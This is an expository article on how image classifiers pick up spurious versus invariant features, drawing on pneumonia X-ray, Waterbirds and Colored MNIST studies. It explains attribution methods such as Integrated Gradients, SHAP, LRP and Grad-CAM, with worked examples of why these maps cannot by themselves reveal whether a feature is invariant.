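# Attribution maps as a way to separate invariant from non-invariant features in deep networks

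## Invariant and spurious features in image classification

An image classifier, today usually a deep neural network, learns from labelled images to predict a label, or a probability for each of several labels, from the pixels of an image. Many properties of the training images predict the label, such as the shape of an animal, the colour of its coat, the scenery behind it, or a mark that a technician left in the corner. Researchers call a feature invariant if its relation to the label holds wherever the images come from, and spurious if it predicts the label in the training images but stops doing so elsewhere. To try to find out which kind a trained network uses, researchers use tools such as attribution maps, which score each pixel by its contribution to the network's output.

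### A pneumonia classifier in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new patients from those two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

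Much of the difference between 0.931 on the pooled test set and 0.815 in Indiana comes from how common the disease was at the two hospitals in the pooled set. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. (Part of that gap is an artefact of labelling, since the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.) A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one already gets 0.861 on the pooled test set. A second network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right on more than 99.9% of the images from either site. Within a single hospital, where knowing the origin is no help, the pneumonia network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its score in Indiana is roughly in line with these. The pooled score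 was higher because it also rewarded the network for telling the two hospitals apart.

To isolate the cause more directly, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and each with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
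|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network performs better on images from its training hospitals as the difference in pneumonia rates between those hospitals grows. On the Indiana images, however, the networks trained on the four skewed cohorts all did worse than the one trained on the balanced cohort. The estimates in the last column are imprecise because Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia (the interval for the first row runs from 0.552 to 0.730).

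Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. Developers hold back part of their data to detect networks that have merely memorised their training images, which this one had not. But a random split leaves the same regularities in both parts, including the gap in pneumonia rates, so a cue to the hospital is as useful on the test images as it was in training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, point out that the validation data developers use to choose between candidate models often share the spurious correlation too, so the score stays high through model selection.

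### Environments, and what counts as invariant

An environment is a source of data with its own statistical regularities. It can be a hospital, a country or an image style, and it can be smaller than one might think: Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used different makes of scanner, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart without a single error. Write $P_e(x, y)$ for the distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$ in environment $e$. A feature $\phi(x)$, meaning any property that one can compute from the image, is invariant over a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if

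$$P_e(y \mid \phi(x)) \text{ is the same for every } e \in \mathcal{E}.$$

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes in other data. Across the five cohorts in the table, a mark that identifies Mount Sinai ranges from a strong sign of pneumonia to a strong sign of its absence. Reliance is how much a model's output changes when a feature changes, and a shortcut is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on. Delzer and Bender note that research communities that seldom cite one another use different terms for this problem, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals).

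A feature is invariant only relative to the set of environments $\mathcal{E}$. For example, it can keep its relation to the label in two hospitals and lose it in a third.

A core feature is one that people judge to be part of what the label means. A feature can be core without being invariant, or invariant without being core, but much of the literature merges the two ideas. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) models an image as $x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$, a function of invariant and environmental features, and describes the invariant features as the cues essential for recognition. For a bird, these include its colour and the shape of its beak and claws, while water scenery is environmental. This is a reasonable model of many datasets.

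A background can be stable across environments without being part of the object. For example, open sea surrounds nearly every living whale in photographs, whatever the coast. Zech and colleagues describe a medical case with worse consequences. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube, so many X-rays labeled pneumothorax show one. A network that detects tubes might work well in many hospitals and still miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. The tube may pass as invariant across a set of hospitals, but it is spurious once X-rays taken before treatment are included as an environment.

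Conversely, a feature of the object itself can vary by region. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that separates white swans from bears. Colour is enough to classify most images but fails on polar bears. Although colour belongs to the animal and not the background, its relation to the label depends on where the photo was taken. This matters when people mark by hand the part of an image that a classifier should use, because their marks record which features are core and may not show which are invariant.

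### Why ordinary training favours the easier feature

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a network's parameters to minimise the average loss on the training images. This objective has no term for stability across environments, so whether the network relies on an invariant or a spurious feature depends only on how much each lowers the loss and how easily the network learns it.

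Networks can rely almost entirely on a simple feature and ignore a complex one that predicts the label just as well or better. Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. They joined pairs of images, a handwritten digit (zero or one) with a photograph (car or truck), so that either half determined the class. Four standard network designs all reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs between images barely changed the networks' outputs, while shuffling the digits made their ranking of the images random. The photographs were learnable, since one of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy on them alone. In a synthetic version, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time and several complex ones always predicted it, but fully connected networks still used the simple feature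 and stopped at about 95% accuracy.

These datasets are extreme by design. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured the tendency by degrees. They separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it), and define shortcut bias as

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}},$$

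where the second term belongs to the statistically best classifier for the same data. The subtraction is needed because some use of a correlated cue can be good statistics. Linear models showed little bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and greater depth increased it. In images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, enlarging the circle pulled a standard network, ResNet-18, towards the circle even where the square was the better predictor. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the objects in front of them, which would go some way to explaining why they so often become shortcuts.

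The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it looked for the shortest description of its training labels. With $N$ images, a candidate model $p$ costs

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A simple spurious model has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. The robust model, which uses the invariant feature, overtakes it at

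$$N^* = \frac{L(p_{\text{robust}}) - L(p_{\text{spurious}})}{D(p_{\text{spurious}}) - D(p_{\text{robust}})}.$$

If the robust model takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, the learner switches to it at 20,000 images. By the same formula, more data can also make the learner less robust. If a complex cue to the environment predicts the training labels even better than the invariant feature does, the learner will switch to that cue once $N$ is large enough.

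### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

To study such failures in photographs while controlling the spurious feature, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It has become a standard test. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs, labelled each as a waterbird or a landbird, and pasted it onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The bird is both the core and the invariant feature by construction, so the complication of the whale and the polar bear does not arise.

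Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier $f$ on the group it serves worst:

$$\min_{g} \; P(f(x) = y \mid \text{group } g).$$

Worst-group accuracy can reveal a reliance on the background that average accuracy hides. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images drawn like the training set, but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with standard training until it fitted every training image, and it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. After a single pass through the training images, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. The averages differ by only 3.5 points, while the worst-group accuracies differ by 53.3.

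Measuring this requires knowing beforehand that the background is the feature to group by. It also requires enough test images of rare groups such as waterbirds on land, so Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set. They then weighted the groups by their training proportions to compute the average.

Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds to check that the background's influence on a classifier comes from more than how well it predicts the label. They held the bird's reliability as a predictor at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell far more than a statistically optimal classifier's would. Accuracy rose again when they removed patches of the background, enlarged the bird or took away the background's colour.

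### Colored MNIST and invariant risk minimisation

The other standard test is Colored MNIST, which adds colour to images of handwritten digits. The label marks whether the digit is low or high, and the strength of its correlation with colour differs between environments. Marty and colleagues tested their formula on a variant. Their networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit's shape when trained on more. In a second series, they gave each image a watermark from a bank of patterns specific to its environment. Those networks used shape at intermediate training set sizes and switched to the watermark at large ones. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The switches were gradual, and networks used both features near the crossover.

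Colored MNIST comes from the work of Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, who proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019. The method looks for a representation of the image, $\Phi$, on which one and the same classifier $w$ is optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e,$$

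where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Suppose that shape agrees with the label on 75% of the images everywhere, while colour agrees on 90% in one training environment and 80% in another of equal size. On the pooled images colour is right 85% of the time, so ordinary training will follow colour however many images it gets. But a classifier that sees only colour should put a probability of 0.9 on the matching label in one environment and 0.8 in the other, and no single setting is optimal in both. For shape the right figure is 0.75 in each. The constraint therefore rules colour out, at a price of ten points of training accuracy, which pays off in a third environment where colour agrees with the label on only 10% of the images. It works because the two training environments differ. Had colour agreed on 90% in both, it would have passed.

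Methods that try to suppress spurious features work less reliably on real data. Delzer and Bender note that independent benchmarks have given mixed results for these methods, and that ordinary training has sometimes matched or beaten the best of them. Even when the methods succeed, they may not reveal what the network has learned. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that neither invariant risk minimisation nor training that uses group labels gives evidence, in the image itself, of which cues the trained network uses. A network that scores better in a new hospital may be using the lungs or some cue that the hospitals happen to share. The cue may also be hard to spot by eye. Networks can classify a patient's sex and race from brain scans in which clinicians generally cannot point to the features responsible.

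Which features a model relies on is a separate question from whether their relation to the label is stable across environments. In Zech and colleagues' X-ray study, heatmaps of a network that identifies the hospital highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. The heatmaps don't show whether the token also affected the scores of the pneumonia network, which is a different model. No heatmap of either network could have shown that a hospital's markings stop predicting pneumonia in Indiana. Showing that required the disease rates of two hospitals and X-rays from a third.

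## How an attribution map is computed and what it says

An attribution map is computed from a trained network, one image and one class. The image is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each pixel and colour channel, so a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$. The network's score for the class is $f(x)$. Researchers usually take the raw score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. An attribution method returns a number $\phi_i$ for each $x_i$, or one for each region of the image. Some methods also need a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, or a sample of other images. None of the methods takes labels as input, so the relation between a feature and the label can affect the map only through what the network learned in training.

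### Slopes: the input gradient and SmoothGrad

The simplest of these maps is the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ measures how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient

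$$w_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all of these slopes in a single backward pass. A colour image has three slopes per pixel, one for each colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest absolute value at each pixel, so their map has the full resolution of the image but doesn't show the slope's sign or which colour channel it came from.

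A large value means that a small change to the pixel would move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. They added a colour segmentation step because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose training data marked where the objects were.

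Raw gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the whole image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced part of the noise to the slopes themselves. They moved in small steps from one image to another that looks the same to a person. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the slope for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

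$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The output has the same resolution as the gradient map. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest pictures with $\sigma$ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because no correct map was known for their network, so a map that looked more sensible may just have been closer to what the viewer expected. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in the raw gradient may accurately show what the network uses.

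### From slopes to contributions

A slope measures what would happen if a pixel changed slightly, which is different from how much the pixel contributes to the present score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes \$105,000 of the final capital and the second \$10,000. Multiplying each slope by the value of its input gives these contributions, and the same product for a network is called gradient times input:

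$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Positive scores mark pixels that raise the class score, and negative scores mark pixels that lower it. The scores come at full resolution from one backward pass. The maps look sharper than gradient maps, although Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the edges of the photograph itself. A worse side effect, they note, is that a black ball on a white background gets no attribution even when the network correctly recognises it, because software usually encodes black as zero.

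Gradient times input also fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the nonlinear function most image classifiers use. The network's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no attribution, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

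Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$ and multiplies it by the distance each input has moved:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

With a black baseline, this means fading the image in from black and adding up the gradients along the way. In the single-input example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the whole change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations. The map has the same resolution as the image.

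Integrated Gradients is complete. Completeness means that the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

This makes it possible to speak of shares, such as the percentage of a score that comes from the background. It fixes the total and leaves open how a method divides it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how far the division depends on the baseline with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives one half to each input. From $(1, 0)$ it gives everything to $x_2$, the only input that differs from the baseline. Both maps are complete and neither contains an error, because they compare the same output with different starting points. In an image with a black baseline, the black pixels are the ones that do not differ, so the black ball still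 gets zero. (Completeness is no guarantee of reliability either, as the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, make precise.)

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing what a group of players earns together. The players here are the inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the network's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present and something else stands in for the rest. The score of input $i$ is

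$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs. To see what the formula does, imagine bringing the inputs in one at a time in a random order and noting how much the output changes when $i$ arrives. The average of that change over all orders is $\phi_i$. The scores are complete, with $v$ of the empty set as the baseline output.

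An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible for more than about 20 inputs. Users therefore estimate the scores by sampling some of the orders, or by fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs for a sample of sets. Even this takes a lot of computation when each pixel is an input. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single order for a 100 × 100 pixel image takes 10,000 runs of the network. Users often group the pixels into regions and give each region one score, so the grouping they choose determines the map's resolution.

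SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when both are computed correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the straight line from baseline to input, so raising $x_2$ alone would not change the output. The Shapley value attributes half to each, because the output changes only once both inputs have been switched from their baseline values, and it averages over the two orders of switching them. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

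A user of SHAP must also choose what replaces an absent input. The replacement can be a fixed baseline value, a value drawn from other images regardless of what is present, or a value drawn from images that resemble the present part. Only the last option keeps the inputs realistic, but it lets correlations in the data affect the map, as the two-feature example below shows.

### Passing the score back: layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

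Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, starts from the class score at the top of the network and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, down to the pixels. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and gets inputs of 3 and 1 from two units below it. Those units then receive 1.5 and 0.5. In general, if unit $i$ sends $z_{ji}$ (its activation times the connecting weight) to unit $j$ in the next layer, whose total input including a constant term is $z_j$, the common $\epsilon$-rule is

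$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} \, r_j,$$

where the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by values near zero. Apart from what $\epsilon$ and the constant terms absorb, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores sum to the output. The result is a signed map at full resolution from one backward pass.

For networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains a proof, and Ancona and colleagues derive the same result by rewriting LRP as a gradient computation with altered slopes. Agreement between the two maps on such a network therefore doesn't independently confirm either one. With other nonlinear functions the scores differ, and LRP can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function. A related method, DeepLIFT,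 propagates backward the difference between each activation and its value on a baseline input. In most of Ancona and colleagues' tests, its results were close to those of Integrated Gradients and took a fraction of the computation.

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, which in many networks is the deepest layer that still has a spatial layout. It consists of a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a small grid of activations that respond to some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions in a feature map to get a single weight, and then adds up the feature maps with these weights:

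$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big).$$

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes Grad-CAM as a variation on gradient times input, computed at the last convolutional layer instead of the image, with the gradient averaged over positions. The final ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map leaves out evidence against the class and the scores are not complete.

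A Grad-CAM heatmap starts as a coarse grid, with 14 × 14 cells for VGG, a standard network design. Interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the image, so the heatmap's smooth blobs come from only 196 numbers. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that such a map can locate a cat but doesn't make clear why the network chose the class "tiger cat". To recover details such as the stripes, they multiply the map by a fine-grained gradient map. The Grad-CAM map also explains only the end of the network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele argue in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that this is much easier than explaining the network from the pixels up. They found that apparent differences in quality between some methods vanish when researchers apply them at the same layer.

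### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of the image with a grey square in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), ran the classifier again and watched how its output changed. If $x_{\setminus R}$ is the image with region $R$ covered, the score of the region is

$$\phi_R = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}).$$

The square then moves to the next position. Rao and colleagues use squares of 16 × 16 pixels in steps of 8, which takes 729 runs of the network for a 224 × 224 image and produces a map of 27 × 27 positions. Occlusion comes closest to measuring reliance directly, since it changes the image and records how the output changes. But the scores depend on the size of the square. Ancona and colleagues found that they concentrated on the main subject of a photograph only with larger squares.

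Covering one region at a time can also miss redundant cues. Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with single-pixel occlusion on a network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, while occlusion did not. They then deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them. The output fell faster at first with occlusion's ranking, but after about 20 pixels it had fallen further with Integrated Gradients' ranking. Changing any one pixel in the middle had little effect on the output because the others still showed that the space was empty, but changing many of them together had a large effect. Ancona and colleagues proved that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they studied gives scores that match the effect of removing every possible set of pixels.

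| Method | Resolution | Computation per image | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | pixel | 1 backward pass | no |
| SmoothGrad | pixel | about 50 backward passes | no |
| Gradient times input | pixel | 1 backward pass | only in special cases, such as ReLU networks without constant terms |
| Integrated Gradients | pixel | 20 to 300 backward passes | yes |
| SHAP | pixel or chosen region | $2^d$ runs if exact, usually a sample | yes |
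| LRP ($\epsilon$-rule) | pixel | 1 backward pass | nearly, for a baseline output of zero |
| Grad-CAM | grid cell, e.g. 14 × 14 | 1 partial backward pass | no |
| Occlusion | square, at each step | 1 run per position | no |

### A model with one invariant and one spurious feature

On a linear model, most of these methods give the same scores. Ancona and colleagues proved that with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion of single inputs all give input $i$ the score $w_i x_i$. SHAP with the same baseline does too. A linear model is therefore a good place to check what can be learned about invariance from a correct attribution.

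Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let a model see two features. The feature $x_1$ is $y$ plus noise of variance 1, in every environment. In environment A, where the training data come from, $x_2$ is $y$ plus noise of variance 0.25. In environment B it is $-y$ plus the same noise. So $x_1$ is invariant and $x_2$ is spurious, and $x_2$ is the more accurate predictor in the training data. Least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the average of $(y - w_1 x_1 - w_2 x_2)^2$, leads in environment A to the equations

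$$2 w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + 1.25\, w_2 = 1,$$

with the solution $w_1 = 1/6$ and $w_2 = 2/3$. At the typical input $x = (1, 1)$ the output is $5/6$, and $x_2$ accounts for $2/3$ of a point, or 80% of it. If the model predicts the sign of its output, it is right 98.7% of the time in environment A and 9.0% of the time in environment B. Refitting the model on data from environment B gives the weights $1/6$ and $-2/3$.

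| Model | Weights | Attributions at the typical input for $y = +1$ where it was fitted | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted in A | 1/6, 2/3 | 1/6, 2/3 at (1, 1) | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Fitted in B | 1/6, −2/3 | 1/6, 2/3 at (1, −1) | 9.0% | 98.7% |
| $x_1$ alone | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The attributions correctly reflect how much the models rely on each feature in both environments. Setting $x_2$ to zero moves the output four times as far as setting $x_1$ to zero. When the model from environment A is applied to a typical case of $y = +1$ in environment B, the input is $(1, -1)$ and the attributions are $1/6$ and $-2/3$, so the map correctly identifies $x_2$ as the source of the error. But the maps in the first two rows are identical, though the two models make opposite predictions from $x_2$. Neither map shows that $x_2$ is the unstable feature. If $x_1$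 had reversed in environment B instead, the model from environment A and all its maps would have been the same, and only its accuracy in B would have differed, at 91.0% instead of 9.0%.

Finding the invariant feature requires comparing the probability of the label given each feature across environments. For $x_1$, the log-odds of $y = +1$ are $2x_1$ in both environments. For $x_2$, they are $8x_2$ in environment A and $-8x_2$ in environment B. Comparing the fitted weights also works here, because $w_1$ stays at $1/6$ while $w_2$ changes sign, but it is less reliable. In a third environment where $x_2$ was unrelated to the label, refitting would give weights of $1/2$ and $0$, so the invariant feature's weight would triple. If environment B is possible, one would want the model in the last row of the table, and penalizing the attribution to $x_2$ is one way to approach it.

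Even the 80% figure depends on how reliance is defined. If SHAP is computed with the version of $v$ that fills in a missing feature with its expected value given the feature that is present, the scores at $x = (1, 1)$ are about 0.34 for $x_1$ and 0.50 for $x_2$, so the spurious feature's share falls to 60% for the same model. In environment A, a value of 1 for $x_1$ makes it likely that $y = +1$ and therefore that $x_2$ is positive, so this version attributes some of the effect of $x_2$ to $x_1$. It therefore understates the model's use of the shortcut, because it mixes the model's behaviour with a correlation that will not last.

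### Suppressor variables

A feature can also get a large attribution without predicting the label at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the case for recordings of brain activity. One channel measures a signal of interest $y$ mixed with a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the other measures only the disturbance:

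$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ perfectly, with weights $1$ and $-1$. Its second input, $x_2$, is a suppressor variable, which contains no information about $y$ on its own and is useful only because it removes noise from $x_1$. If $y = 1$ and $d = 2$, the attributions are $3$ and $-2$, so $x_2$ receives 40% of the total absolute attribution. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who uses such weights to decide which part of the brain carries a function could cut in the wrong place.

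A suppressor can even get more weight than the informative input. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in their average value of $x_1$, but the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The best linear classifier gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for $x_1$, 0.04 for $x_2$ and 0.92 for the classifier's output.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general rule. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only $x_1$ depends on the label, the optimal weights are in the ratio

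$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

The suppressor gets some weight whenever the noise is correlated. Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that a range of methods give the inputs of this classifier. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP gave $x_2$ a non-zero score, and so did deleting an input and shuffling its values, two procedures researchers often use to check other methods. Keeping only the highest scores does not help, since the suppressor's score can be the highest. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports the same weakness in experiments on synthetic data where the right answer is known.

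So attribution on the background of an image does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut. In photographs of birds taken in varying light, a bird's brightness depends on both its plumage and the light, while the background's brightness depends only on the light. A network that identifies the plumage by comparing the two will have attribution on the background, even if the background is equally bright for every species. Covering the background would make this network worse in every environment where the same light falls on bird and background, although the comparison would fail in flash photographs, where the bird is lit and the background is dark. A background can also be informative by itself without being spurious, like the sea around a whale.

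Telling a suppressor from a shortcut takes information about the data. One can ask whether the background predicts the label on its own. In Waterbirds it does, while in the example with the varying light it does not. Haufe and colleagues build this check into a formula for linear models. They multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs,

$$a = \text{Cov}(x)\, w,$$

which gives the covariance of each input with the model's output. For the model $x_1 - x_2$ the result is $(1, 0)$, and the suppressor drops out. Among the methods that Wilming and colleagues analysed, the ones that gave the suppressor a score of zero all used the statistics of the data in some such way.

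This correction does not find spurious features, though. For the two-feature model from environment A, the same formula gives $(1, 1)$, because the spurious feature is associated with the label there, as strongly as the invariant one by this measure. In environment B, the refitted model gives $(1, -1)$, so comparing the environments again separates the two features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) goes further, concluding that methods which give scores to suppressors cannot settle questions about confounding, because they already fail to recognise which features have any statistical association with the label.

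Wilming and colleagues prove that a perfect linear model with two inputs can have large attribution scores on an input that carries no information about the label, though they expect real suppressors to carry at least a little. Their proof does not measure how often deep image classifiers use backgrounds as suppressors. When a background is known to predict the label, a shortcut is often the more likely explanation for its large scores.

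### Features that share pixels

So far, each feature has had its own input. In an image, several features can occupy the same pixels, and a map with one score per pixel cannot separate them. Colored MNIST is a clear example, because a digit's colour and shape both lie in its strokes.

Take a version with two colour channels and a black background. Let $m_{ij}$ be the brightness of the stroke at pixel $(i, j)$, which is zero outside the digit. A red digit has $m_{ij}$ in the red channel $R$ and zeros in the green channel $G$, and a green digit has the reverse. Now compare two linear models. One uses only colour and subtracts the total green from the total red. The other uses only shape and compares the strokes, whatever their colour, with a template $t$ that is positive where high digits tend to have strokes and negative where low digits do:

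$$f_{\text{colour}} = \sum_{i,j} (R_{ij} - G_{ij}), \qquad f_{\text{shape}} = \sum_{i,j} t_{ij} (R_{ij} + G_{ij}).$$

On a red digit, gradient times input gives pixel $(i, j)$ a score of $m_{ij}$ under the colour model and $t_{ij} m_{ij}$ under the shape model. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients, LRP, SHAP and single-pixel occlusion give the same scores. Both maps are zero outside the strokes. The colour model's map reproduces the digit exactly, so a researcher who hoped the network had learned shapes would probably take it as confirmation. The shape model's map is patchier, with some strokes positive and others negative.

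Keeping the colour channels separate does not help with gradient times input, because the green channel of a red digit is zero and so scores zero under either model. The raw gradient does differ between the models. Its values in the two channels are $+1$ and $-1$ under the colour model, and $t_{ij}$ in both under the shape model. But the usual map discards this by keeping only the largest absolute value at each pixel, which is 1 everywhere for the colour model.

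Changing the feature itself shows whether a model relies on it. Recolouring the digit from red to green flips the sign of the colour model's output and leaves the shape model's output unchanged. This test measures reliance on colour rather than on a set of pixels, but it requires someone to suspect colour beforehand and to change it without changing anything else. Changing only one feature is easy with a synthetic digit, but harder with the texture of an animal's coat or the noise of an X-ray scanner, which extends over the whole image.

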